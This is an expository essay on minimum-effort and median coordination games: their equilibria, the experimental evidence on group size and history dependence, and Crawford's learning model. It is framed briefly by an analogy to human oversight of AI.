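# Coordination failure and history dependence in minimum-effort games, and what they imply for human oversight of AI

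## The minimum-effort game and the theories of which equilibrium is played

In a minimum-effort game, also known as a weak-link game, each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward rises with the lowest effort that anyone makes. Each player's own effort is deducted from their reward, whether or not the others match it. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) gives the example of a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone is there. All the members would like it to start on time, but they dislike waiting, so each prefers to arrive just as the last of the others does. They therefore all come on time if they expect the meeting to start on time, and all come ten minutes late if they expect it to start ten minutes late, even though they would all prefer the punctual start.

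Both patterns are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. A coordination failure occurs when a group settles on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of laboratory evidence, point out that economists also use the phrase for groups that don't reach any equilibrium. "Miscoordination" is a clearer name for this second problem.

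Human oversight of AI can have a similar structure. Suppose a person can correct an AI system's mistake only if the system raises the matter before acting and the person then looks into it. Neither effort achieves much without the other, and each side may hold back because it expects the other to hold back.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the idea long before game theory existed. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), a group of hunters can catch a stag only if each keeps to his post, but a hunter who sees a hare within reach will chase it and care little that his companions lose their prey. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) quote the passage in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* and concede that Rousseau credited his hunters with far less foresight than game theorists do. In the modern version, even a hunter who reasons perfectly may chase hares because he doubts that the others will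 stay.

The economist John Bryant revived this structure in 1983 in a model of underemployment. In such a model, an economy can remain at low output because everyone expects little of the others, even though they would all be better off with higher output. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) then tested a simple version of the game in the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, and most later experiments build on theirs.

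### Payoffs and equilibria

Each of n players chooses an effort, and player i receives

a · min(e) − b · e_i + c, with a > b > 0.

Here e_i is the player's own effort and min(e) is the lowest effort in the group, the player's own included. The number a is what one more unit of the group minimum is worth to each player, b is the cost of one unit of one's own effort, and c is a fixed sum that keeps payoffs positive. In the main version of the experiment efforts ran from 1 to 7, with a = $0.20, b = $0.10 and c = $0.60. The cost ratio b/a, the price of a unit of effort relative to what it can bring in, was therefore one half. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, prints the resulting payoffs in dollars:

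| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

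The empty cells cannot occur because the group minimum is never above a player's own effort. Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10.

Every common effort level is an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing effort alone. Suppose all players choose 5 and earn $1.10 each. A player who alone moves up to 6 pays for an extra unit of effort without raising the minimum, and earns $1.00. A player who alone drops to 4 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum also falls, and so earns $1.00 too. The same reasoning applies at any level and for any number of players, as long as a is larger than b, though at the top and bottom of the scale a player can move in only one direction.

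All players also rank these equilibria in the same order. When everyone chooses effort k, each player earns (a − b)k + c, so each player earns 10 cents more when everyone moves up one step. Economists call such equilibria Pareto-ranked.

*The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game* (Cartwright, 2018) stresses that the best outcome for the group in this game is itself an equilibrium. A player who is sure that the others will choose 7 wants to choose 7 too, so the players need enough confidence in one another, but no threats or bribes. The prisoner's dilemma is easy to confuse with the minimum-effort game, but its players need something that changes their incentives, such as an enforceable contract. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, even though both prefer mutual cooperation.

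### How much confidence high effort requires

Raising effort by one unit, from k − 1 to k, costs a player b for certain. It adds a to the player's payoff only if every other player chooses k or more, because otherwise the minimum does not rise. If the player thinks this has probability M, the expected gain is aM − b, which is positive only if M is greater than b/a. Cartwright proves this for any effort level and any beliefs about the others. With the laboratory payoffs, the player must think it more likely than not that everyone else will choose at least k.

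In a pair, "everyone else" is one person. In a larger group it is a crowd, and if its members choose independently the probabilities multiply. Let q be the chance that any one of them chooses k or more. All n − 1 of them do so with probability q^(n−1), so the extra unit pays only if

q > (b/a)^(1/(n−1)).

With b/a at one half, q must exceed 0.50 in a pair, 0.71 in a group of three, 0.92 in a group of nine and about 0.95 in a group of fifteen. A fairly trusting player might think each of the others is 90% likely to make the higher effort. In a pair, the extra unit of effort then gains the player 8 cents on average. In a group of fifteen, the chance that all fourteen others make the higher effort is only 23%, so the extra unit loses about 5 cents on average.

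Lowering the cost of effort helps large groups much less than pairs. Halving b, which reduces the cost ratio to one quarter, lowers the confidence a player needs from 0.50 to 0.25 in a pair, but only from 0.95 to 0.91 in a group of fifteen.

The calculation assumes that players choose independently, which Cartwright considers natural in a laboratory where players are anonymous and cannot talk. A player who expected the other fourteen to all make the same choice would need only as much confidence in them as in a single partner. It is also unclear how much people reason this way. In 1991 Crawford wrote that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in small groups and a poor one in large groups. But Cartwright compared first-round choices across several experiments and found no systematic difference between group sizes. He cites earlier work suggesting that players in larger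 groups behave as if they faced a single partner. If so, group size matters less for people's first choices than for what happens in later rounds.

Cartwright also finds equilibria in which players randomise. The seven-effort game has 21 of them. In each, every player mixes between two efforts and picks the higher with probability (b/a)^(1/(n−1)), the same number as before, because that probability makes the others indifferent between the two. These equilibria make poor predictions. Raising the cost of effort increases the probability of high effort in them, because players then stay indifferent only if the others are more likely to choose the higher effort. The expected payoff is also no better than if everyone chose the lower of the two efforts.

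### Payoff dominance and the case against it

None of this determines which equilibrium a group will play. Game theorists have long had stricter tests than Nash's for ruling out implausible equilibria, but the standard ones check whether players would stick to an equilibrium once they expect it. All seven equilibria, in which everyone chooses the same effort level, pass these tests because anyone who deviates alone earns less.

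One answer is that players will choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In this game, it is the one in which everyone chooses 7. The usual argument for this answer goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining. The players all know that if they could talk, they would persuade each other to choose 7, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

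Van Damme and Carlsson do not find the argument fully convincing, because it comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. In their example, a bet pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to accept. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking with the stranger, and it is hard to call such people irrational.

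Players hold back because of strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the others will choose even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. A player may know that 7 is the best common choice and still wonder whether the others see it, or whether they trust everyone else to see it. Crawford adds that such doubts are self-confirming, because when one player chooses 1 out of caution, the others had good reason to be cautious.

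The secure choice, the one with the best worst case, is at the opposite extreme from payoff dominance. Here it is effort 1, which earns $0.70 whatever anyone else does. Security is a crude general rule for predicting behaviour, because it picks the lowest effort in both pairs and large groups, and would do so even if effort cost almost nothing. Devetag and Ortmann regard risk dominance as more persuasive.

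### Risk dominance

Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much players lose if they deviate alone. In a game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, work through the case in which effort can only be 1 or 2. If both players choose 1, a player who switches to 2 alone loses b. If both choose 2, a player who switches to 1 alone loses a − b. High effort is therefore risk-dominant if (a − b)² is greater than b², or equivalently if the cost ratio is below one half.

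The laboratory payoffs are exactly on that line. A player who moves alone from the worst equilibrium to effort 7 earns $0.10 instead of $0.70, and one who moves alone from the best equilibrium to effort 1 earns $0.70 instead of $1.30. Both lose 60 cents, so risk dominance does not favor either equilibrium when two people play.

Extending the idea to larger groups requires further assumptions, and theorists have made different ones. To simplify, we can allow only two effort levels and rescale the payoffs as a stag hunt, a two-choice coordination game with a better but riskier equilibrium and a worse but safer one. A hunter who goes for the stag then gets 1 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes for hares always gets the cost ratio b/a.

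In their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten imagined an outside observer who tries to guess what each hunter will do. The observer supposes that each hunter expects the others either all to join or all to stay away, and treats every probability the hunter might give to all of them joining as equally likely. A hunter joins if he thinks this probability is above b/a, so the observer puts the chance that he joins at 1 − b/a. The observer also treats the hunters as independent, so the chance that all of a hunter's n − 1 companions join is (1 − b/a)^(n−1). If that is larger than b/a, joining is the best reply and the stag hunt is risk-dominant. For two hunters, this requires b/a to be below one half, the same threshold as before. For fifteen, b/a must be below about 0.13.

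Werner Güth proposed a different extension in 1990, in which each player assumes that everyone else will do whatever one representative opponent does. The threshold then stays at one half however many players there are. Van Damme and Carlsson find this result counterintuitive, and Güth himself saw it as a possible weakness. The two approaches differ because Güth's treats the other players' choices as perfectly correlated, while Harsanyi and Selten's observer treats them as independent.

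Harsanyi and Selten knew that the justification for payoff dominance was open to question, but their full theory still puts it ahead of risk dominance. The theory therefore predicts that everyone will choose 7, in both pairs and large groups. Crawford worked out what it predicts without that priority. Large groups should then choose 1. For players matched at random in pairs, risk dominance is tied, and a further tie-breaking procedure selects 4, the middle of the scale. Neither version matched more than 37% of players' first choices in the minimum-effort experiments, which is a poor result for a theory that assigns one definite choice to every player.

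### The potential function

A more tractable way to bring in group size uses a potential function, one function whose change equals the gain or loss of any player who alone changes choice. Many games have none. The minimum-effort game does, as Goeree and Holt show, and apart from a constant it is

a · min(e) − b · Σe_i,

where Σe_i is the sum of all players' efforts. When one player alone changes effort, the costs of the others stay put, so this expression moves by exactly the amount that the player gains or loses. Anyone who improves their own payoff also moves the group uphill on the potential. Every common effort level is a peak in the sense that no single player can climb from it, and the proposal is that groups will tend towards the highest peak.

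When everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential is (a − nb)e. It rises with effort if b/a is less than 1/n and falls if b/a is greater. For a pair, the threshold is one half, which agrees with risk dominance. For a group of fifteen, it is about 0.07. The ratio in the laboratory was one half, far above that threshold, so the potential is greatest when everyone chooses 1. The players' combined earnings, by contrast, always rise with common effort. They count both the benefit of a higher minimum and the cost of effort n times, while the potential counts the cost n times but the benefit only once.

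The players do not try to maximise the potential, so the proposal needs further support. Goeree and Holt draw that support from a theory of noisy choice, in which players gradually move towards higher payoffs but make random errors.

Van Damme and Carlsson derive the same threshold differently. Suppose the hunters cannot see exactly how much the hares are worth, and each makes an estimate with a small error. Hunters go for the stag if their estimates are below some switching point and for the hares if they are above it. If a hunter's estimate is exactly at that point, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the n hunters' estimates. All the others join the stag hunt only if his estimate is the highest, which happens with probability 1/n. So he does better by joining only if hares are worth less than 1/n. This holds however small the errors are, because each hunter's doubt about what the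 others believe undermines the hunt.

Shared uncertainty about the value of the hares destroys the stag-hunting equilibrium, but the same paper shows that rare, independent lapses need not. Suppose each hunter independently has a small chance ε of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. Stag hunting survives as an equilibrium as long as (1 − ε)^(n−1) is at least b/a. With fifteen hunters and b/a equal to one half, it survives if ε is below about one in twenty. In van Damme and Carlsson's view, which kind of doubt matters depends on the situation.

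For the two-effort game the principles compare as follows. The figures for fifteen players come from putting n = 15 into each formula.

| Principle | Pair: high effort wins if b/a is | Group of 15: high effort wins if b/a is | Outcome when b/a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | below 1 | below 1 | high effort in both |
| Security | never | never | low effort in both |
| Güth's extension of risk dominance | below 0.50 | below 0.50 | tie in both |
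| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | below 0.50 | below about 0.13 | tie in a pair, low effort in the group |
| Greatest potential | below 0.50 | below about 0.07 | tie in a pair, low effort in the group |

### Learning and basins of attraction

All these principles select an equilibrium from the payoffs alone. People who play repeatedly also learn from earlier rounds, so where they start can affect which equilibrium they reach. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a learning process leads to it.

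Crawford illustrated this in 1991 with a two-effort stag hunt in which high effort earns 2 if everyone in the game makes it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always earns 1. Players gradually shift towards whichever effort has been earning more. Suppose first that the members of a large population meet in random pairs. High effort then earns more on average whenever more than half the population makes it. The outcome therefore depends on early play, because the population moves to the high-effort equilibrium from any starting point above one half and to the low-effort equilibrium from any point below, which makes the two basins of attraction equally large.

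When the whole population plays a single game together, one person who switches to low effort still earns 1, while everyone who stays with high effort earns 0. Low effort is now more successful, so it spreads. The good equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, since the first person to switch gives up a payoff of 2 for a payoff of 1. But its basin contains only the point where every player starts with high effort, so the population cannot return to it after even one player switches. Crawford found the same contrast with seven efforts. In random pairs drawn from four or more players, any common effort can withstand a lone deviation, but in the whole-group game only the lowest can. This fits the 1990 experiments, in which large groups fell towards the lowest effort.

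Crawford himself warned against taking the stability test too literally. If the rules changed so that the hunt could succeed even when a few players slacked, high effort would pass the test, but few people would expect a large group to behave much differently. The high-effort equilibrium would again have a basin of attraction, but a very small one, and players whose initial efforts vary widely would be unlikely to start inside it.

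## The 1990 experiments: large groups fall to the lowest effort

Van Huyck and colleagues recruited undergraduates at Texas A&M University and had them play the game repeatedly in groups of 14 to 16. The students chose their efforts simultaneously and could not talk before or during play. After each round, the experimenters announced only the lowest effort in the group. A student could work out her own earnings from this, but not how many others had chosen the minimum. In a few cases the experimenters announced everyone's effort instead, and Crawford concluded from the comparison that this made little difference. A student's total earnings from a typical two-hour session could range from $5.74 to $35.30, so careless choices were expensive.

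Every group began with ten rounds of treatment A, which used the payoffs in the table above. Most groups then played treatment B, in which effort cost nothing, followed by treatment A′, which restored the original cost. Some finished with treatment C, in which the experimenters split the group into pairs that played for the original payoffs. The students learned the rules of each treatment only just before it began.

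The first round of each treatment shows what students expected of one another before they had any experience of that treatment. Crawford's tabulation gives these percentages:

| First-round effort | A: large group | B: large group, effort free | A′: large group, cost restored | C: reshuffled pairs | C: fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 84 | 25 | 37 | 42 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
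| 5 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 37 | 23 | 26 |
| Number of students | 107 | 91 | 91 | 30 | 31 |

### The fall in treatment A

The large groups started with fairly high efforts. In the first round 72% of the students chose 5 or more, and only two of the 107 chose 1. The most popular choices were 5 and 7. Crawford interprets 7 as the obvious best choice for the group, and 5 as a cautious but still optimistic choice by students who doubted that 7 would be obvious to everyone.

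These efforts were much too high for groups of that size. Suppose a student faces fourteen others whose efforts are independent draws from the first column of the table. The chance that all fourteen choose at least 2 is about 77%, but the chance that they all choose at least 3 is about 39%. With a cost ratio of one half, raising effort by one unit increases expected earnings only if the chance that all the others choose at least the new level is above 50%, so the best choice is 2. Against a single partner drawn from the same column, the best choice would be 5, which is close to the students' average of 5.2. This fits Cartwright's observation that people in large groups begin as if they faced one partner.

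The minimum then fell quickly. The economist Roberto Weber notes in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that it was 1 in all seven groups in every round after the third. Individual students came down more slowly, but by round 10, 72% chose effort 1, and it was the most common choice in every group. The rest still chose higher efforts, so some miscoordination remained, and it cost them money. A student who chose 2 when the minimum was 1 earned 60 cents instead of the 70 cents for choosing 1.

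### Free effort and the return of the cost

Treatment B, in which effort was free, makes it unlikely that the groups failed to coordinate because students misunderstood the game. With free effort, choosing 7 never earns less than another choice and sometimes earns more, so a student who understands the payoffs has no reason to choose anything else. In the first round 84% chose 7, even though they had just spent ten rounds in groups that fell to the lowest effort, and by the fifth round 96% did. Crawford therefore attributes the earlier failure, when effort was costly, to strategic uncertainty.

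When the experimenters restored the cost of effort in treatment A′, the students could look back to treatment B, where nearly everyone had chosen 7 under different payoffs, or to treatment A, where the payoffs were the same as in A′ and most students had ended up choosing 1. Their first choices reflected both precedents, with 25% choosing 7 and 56% choosing 1 or 2. By the fifth round, 84% were choosing 1, a larger share than treatment A had produced in ten rounds.

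Experience therefore reduced the students' uncertainty, but in Crawford's view mainly by moving their expectations closer to the bad outcome they had already seen. In 10 of 70 rounds in treatment A, only one student was at the minimum. This never happened in 32 rounds of treatment A′, so a student who had chosen a higher effort could never have raised the minimum by persuading just one person.

### Why these results show no history dependence

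Crawford found "no history-dependence whatsoever" in large groups playing the minimum-effort game, although accounts of this literature often say that early play locks a group into a good or bad equilibrium. He did find strong history dependence in median games, where payoffs depend on the group's middle effort.

The first-round choices support him. Only two students in treatment A began at effort 1, so at least five of the seven groups must have started with a higher minimum. If the starting minimum had decided the outcome, those groups would have stayed above 1, but all seven ended at 1. In treatment A′, the students' history affected their first choices and how fast effort fell, but not where the groups ended up.

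The experiments show that large groups fall from the mixed starting points people choose on their own, and that a good precedent under easier payoffs does not prevent this. They cannot show what happens to a large group that already has a record of high effort at full cost. No large group had all its members choose 7 in a round where effort was costly, because the agreement reached in treatment B broke down as soon as the cost returned. Weber later created large groups with such a record by growing them from pairs.

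### Fixed and reshuffled pairs

The pairs in treatment C played for the same payoffs as the large groups in treatment A. In one version, each student kept the same partner throughout, except that an odd number of students left one group of three. In the other, the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round. In both versions, about 40% of students chose 7 in the first round and a quarter chose 1. The students were more optimistic than they had been at the start of treatment A′, even though they had since watched another large group fail to coordinate.

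With fixed partners, 90% of the students reached effort 7 within seven rounds. Weber counts 12 of the 14 fixed pairs as having coordinated on the best equilibrium. With reshuffled partners, efforts rose and fell with no clear trend. Each version had only about 30 students, but the difference suggests that a small group is not enough to produce high effort and that it also matters whether the same two people keep meeting.

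A student with a fixed partner can treat high effort as an investment. Choosing 7 when the partner chooses 1 earns the student 60 cents less than choosing 1 would. If the partner then moves up to 7, both earn 60 cents more per round than they would if both chose 1, so one round at 7 recovers the loss. When partners are reshuffled, the student still bears the cost of setting an example, but most of the benefit goes to strangers.

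But the partner can't see the example directly, because the announcement gives only the pair's minimum. A student who chose 1 and hears that the minimum is 1 doesn't know whether his partner chose 1 or something higher. He can find out by raising his own effort. If he moves to 4 and the minimum rises to 4, his partner must have chosen at least 4. Crawford points out that a player in a pair has good reason to try this, because there is a fair chance that he alone was holding the minimum down. In a group of fifteen, other people are probably at the minimum too, so raising his effort alone would tell him little and cost him money.

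A later experiment supports the investment explanation. In a two-person stag hunt that Devetag and Ortmann describe, Clark and Sefton found that 60% of players with fixed partners chose the risky action in the first round, compared with 30% of players who met a new partner each time. Nobody had played with the others yet, so the difference must come from what players expected to gain in later rounds. In the 1990 pairs, the gap in first choices was much smaller (42% against 37%), so most of the advantage of fixed partners in that experiment developed during play.

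### Crawford's explanation of the fall

Crawford's two-effort stag hunt accounts for much of this pattern. In that game, one low choice can undo high effort when the whole group plays together, but not when players are paired at random. The same thing happens with the laboratory payoffs. Suppose everyone is at 7 and earns $1.30, and one student drops to 6. She now earns only $1.20, but the others earn even less, $1.10, because they paid for effort 7 and got a minimum of 6. If people copy whoever earns the most, effort 6 will spread, and then 5 can displace it in the same way.

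This explains how a fall continues, but not why it begins. Among animals, which inherit their behaviour, a harmful mutation can start the fall. Students choose their efforts deliberately, and a student who expects everyone else to choose 7 has no reason to drop to 6. Crawford considered this the hardest part of the results to explain. His answer was that people don't choose their beliefs, and that differences between those beliefs can start a fall as mutations do in evolution.

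In the model he sketches, players hear the announced minimum and usually choose that effort in the next round. But they interpret the announcement slightly differently, and some choose a little more or less effort. These differences shrink as players gain experience. Without these differences, everyone would move towards the first announced minimum and stay there, so the first round would decide the outcome even in a large group.

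With the differences, the minimum is much more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose 14 players are above the current minimum and each independently has probability z of choosing below it in the next round. The minimum then falls with probability

1 − (1 − z)^14.

This is 13% if z is 1%, 51% if z is 5%, and 69% if z is 8%. But the minimum rises only if everyone at it moves up in the same round and nobody else drops to it. In treatment A, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 rounds (69%) in which it was still above 1. Across treatments A and A′, it rose only once in 102 rounds, by one unit.

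Crawford picked the values of z to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from separate data, so the match at 69% does not test the model. The asymmetry is better supported, because it follows from the rule that the lowest effort counts. It also explains why pairs differ from large groups. At most one member of a pair can be above the minimum, so if z is 8%, the chance of a fall is only 8%. The member at the minimum also has a reason to raise their effort. In the reshuffled pairs, students at their pair's minimum raised their effort by 1.1 on average and those above it lowered theirs by 1.0, which would produce the drift the experimenters observed.

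Under Crawford's explanation, a large group could settle above the lowest effort if its members' beliefs converged quickly enough. In the 1990 experiments they did not, and much of the members' uncertainty about one another remained when the minimum reached 1. In this model, whether a large group has any history dependence therefore depends on how fast its members learn to predict one another compared with how fast the minimum falls.

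### Replications and the effect of group size

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment. Devetag and Ortmann list several studies that used the original payoffs with groups of 6 to 14 people, and others that used similar payoffs with slightly more or fewer efforts to choose from. All found the same fall in their baseline treatments. Weber collected the group minima in the fifth round from several experiments with seven effort levels, including the 1990 one:

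| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum from 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the change happens between groups of two and groups of six. Going from two players to three cuts the share of groups with a minimum of 7 from 86% to 18%, and no group of six or more reached it. Only groups of three were spread widely across the possible outcomes. Some rows are based on very few groups. The table also overstates how uniformly people in large groups behave, because the minimum is 1 even if only one person chooses 1. It is still a good guide to what they earn, because that person's choice sets the benefit for everyone.

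Weber also ran the game for 12 rounds with five new groups of 12 students from Stanford, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. He described the task as finishing sections of a report and made every payoff 40 cents lower than in 1990, so a player who chose 7 when the minimum was 1 lost 30 cents. None of the five groups coordinated above the lowest effort.

### Groups in which players depend only on some of the others

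In all these experiments, a larger group also means that each player depends on more people. Hoelzemann and Li (2021), in *Coordination in the Network Minimum Game*, separated group size from the number of people each player depends on by changing who depends on whom. Each player still pays for their own effort, but their benefit depends only on the lowest effort among themselves and the people they are linked to.

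Suppose six workers stand in a line and each depends only on the one before. The first depends on nobody and does best by choosing 7. The second can work this out and should choose 7 too, and so on down the line, so everyone choosing 7 is the only equilibrium. This remains true if each worker depends on everyone earlier in the line and nobody later. But if the first worker also depends on the last, the dependencies form a loop, and every common effort from 1 to 7 becomes an equilibrium again.

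Hoelzemann and Li tested these arrangements with students in Sydney, who played ten rounds in fixed groups and saw everyone's effort after each round. In groups of six, average effort in the final round was:

| | No loop | One link added to close the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the one before | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| Each depends on everyone before | 6.72 | 2.08 |

Efforts started at middling levels in all four arrangements. They rose over time where there was no loop and tended to fall where there was one. In the densely linked groups, a single extra link reduced the final average from 6.72 to 2.08. Two groups of twelve with dense links but no loop did even better than the groups of six, with everyone choosing 7 in the last round.

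The arrangement without loops had removed all the bad equilibria, so the success of those groups doesn't quite show people overcoming strategic uncertainty. Comparing the two kinds of group with a loop is more informative. Both have the same seven equilibria in which everyone makes the same effort, but effort held up much better when each person depended on only one other. Simple loops of two, three, four and six players finished with averages of 4.50, 4.13, 4.13 and 4.90, and the differences were not statistically significant. Large groups in the standard game therefore seem to fail because each member depends on so many others, rather than because of their size itself.

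A loop of two is the ordinary game for a fixed pair, so the average of 4.50 shows that fixed pairs fall short of the best equilibrium under some payoffs. It is well below what the fixed pairs of 1990 achieved. One likely reason is that effort was more expensive in Sydney. The payoffs there imply a cost ratio of two thirds, so a player had to be at least 67% confident in the partner to make an extra unit of effort worthwhile, compared with 50% in 1990.

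Hoelzemann and Li also checked whether the groups without loops did well simply because the first player set a good example. They added a seventh player to groups of six with a loop. This player depended on nobody and so should always choose 7. The other six did no better, whether or not one of them depended on the newcomer. In the densely linked groups, their final average was 1.69 with such a link and 1.08 without it. Seeing someone choose 7 apparently helps little when that person doesn't depend on the others.

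In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus kept mutual dependence between neighbours but let the players set up an institution, which needed its members' unanimous agreement both to form and to make decisions. Even this weak arrangement raised effort substantially.

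## The median-game experiments: the first round decides the outcome

In the median game, everyone's reward depends on the group's middle effort. Crawford contrasts it with the minimum-effort game by changing the quorum for a faculty meeting. If the meeting can start once half its members have arrived, one latecomer doesn't hold up the rest. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) tested the median game in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*. Groups settled at whatever level their first round produced, whereas large groups in the minimum-effort game had fallen to the lowest effort wherever they began.

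Nine students chose efforts from 1 to 7, again without talking, and the experimenters announced only the median after each round. A student who chose effort e when the median was M received, in dollars,

0.10·M − 0.05·(M − e)² + 0.60.

Each step up in the median is worth 10 cents to everyone. Each student also pays a penalty that grows with the square of their distance from the median, whether they are above it or below:

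| Own effort | Median is 1 | Median is 2 | Median is 3 | Median is 4 | Median is 5 | Median is 6 | Median is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
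| 6 | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 7 | −1.10 | −0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

When everyone chooses the same effort, each student earns the same as in the minimum-effort game, from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. A student who alone switches to a different effort cannot change the median of nine and only pays the penalty. So all seven common efforts are equilibria, and everyone ranks them in the same order. The secure choice is now 3, which never earns less than $0.50.

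### Groups stayed where they started

Students began cautiously, with only 15% choosing 7 in the first round, about half the share in the large minimum-effort groups. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, every group settled within 5 or 10 rounds on the equilibrium at its own first-round median. These medians differed between groups, as did the outcomes. All six groups that played the basic version ended below 7.

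Neither payoff dominance nor security explains this pattern, because each predicts the same outcome for every group. Devetag and Ortmann list three later experiments that reproduced the pattern, one of them with the same payoffs, group size and announcements.

A settled group has trouble leaving its median. If all nine students choose 5, each earns $1.10 per round. They would each earn 20 cents more if they all chose 7, but the median will not move until five of them do. A student who tries 6 alone earns $1.05, and the others do not find out because the announced median is still 5. In a pair that has settled in the minimum-effort game, one person's move up also goes unnoticed, but only two people have to move rather than five.

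The experimenters also varied the payoffs. In one variant, students earned nothing unless they matched the median exactly, and 52% opened with 7. In another, a higher median brought no bonus, so all seven equilibria paid the same, and 41% opened with 4, the middle of the scale. The payoffs affected where groups began, but in both variants the groups again settled at their first median. In a further version, each student played in a group of nine and a group of 27 at the same time, and the experimenters found no statistically significant difference from the ordinary version.

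In 1993 the same experimenters got a different result when they auctioned the nine places in each round among 18 students. Crawford reports that all eight groups bid the price so high that players could recover it only at the best equilibrium, and then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. An auction selects the most optimistic players, but Crawford thinks the result was too good for selection alone to explain. Each player could also infer from the price that the other eight had been willing to pay it, which made sense only if they expected high efforts. The first median therefore has its strong effect when it is the best evidence players have about one another, and the auction gave them better evidence.

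### An example with the same nine players

Suppose nine players open with efforts of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. If payoffs depend on the median, the experimenter announces 5. In the next round everyone expects a median near 5. Two players choose 4, five choose 5 and two choose 6, so the median is still 5. The players see that 5 was a good prediction, their guesses move closer to it, and after another round or two they all choose 5.

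If the minimum counts, the same opening efforts produce an announcement of 3. Everyone now aims for 3, but two players are again slightly low and two slightly high, so the efforts are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the new announcement is 2. The same scatter in the next round lowers it to 1.

The opening beliefs and small errors are the same in both cases. Errors above and below cancel out in the median, but only the low ones affect the minimum.

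### Crawford's learning model

In 1995 Crawford turned the explanation he had sketched in 1991 into a model that he could fit to the experimental data. Crawford gives a simpler version in his 1997 paper. Players again start from different beliefs, and after each announcement player i adjusts according to

x_i,t = β_t · y_(t−1) + (1 − β_t) · x_i,(t−1) + ζ_i,t.

x_i,t is the player's effort in round t, and y_(t−1) is the last announced median or minimum. The weight β_t, between 0 and 1, measures how far the player moves towards the announcement. The last term, ζ_i,t, is a random difference in how the player interprets the announcement, independent of everyone else's. The spread of these differences, σ_t, measures strategic uncertainty in round t, and it shrinks as players learn to predict one another. The full equation also has a trend term, which fades with time.

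The direction of drift is easiest to see if β_t is 1, so that everyone aims at the last announcement and misses by a random amount. The announcement then changes by

y_t − y_(t−1) = σ_t · s_t,

where s_t is the median, or the minimum, of the players' misses after scaling them to a spread of one. If the misses follow a bell curve, the median of nine of them is zero on average. The minimum of nine is about −1.5 on average. Each round therefore pulls the minimum down by about one and a half times the current spread, while the median moves only by chance.

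How far a group travels depends on how fast the spread shrinks. For illustration, suppose the spread is one step of effort in the second round. The table gives the total movement after that, ignoring the ends of the scale:

| Spread after each round | Median of nine | Minimum of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | no drift, chance movement of about 0.5 steps | drifts down 3 steps |
| Falls by a tenth | no drift, chance movement of about 0.9 steps | drifts down 15 steps |

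With slow learning, the minimum reaches the bottom of a seven-step scale from any starting point, while the median stays within about a step of where it began. Once the spread has fallen to zero, the group in either game stays where it has drifted, because everyone predicts the announcement correctly and has no reason to change.

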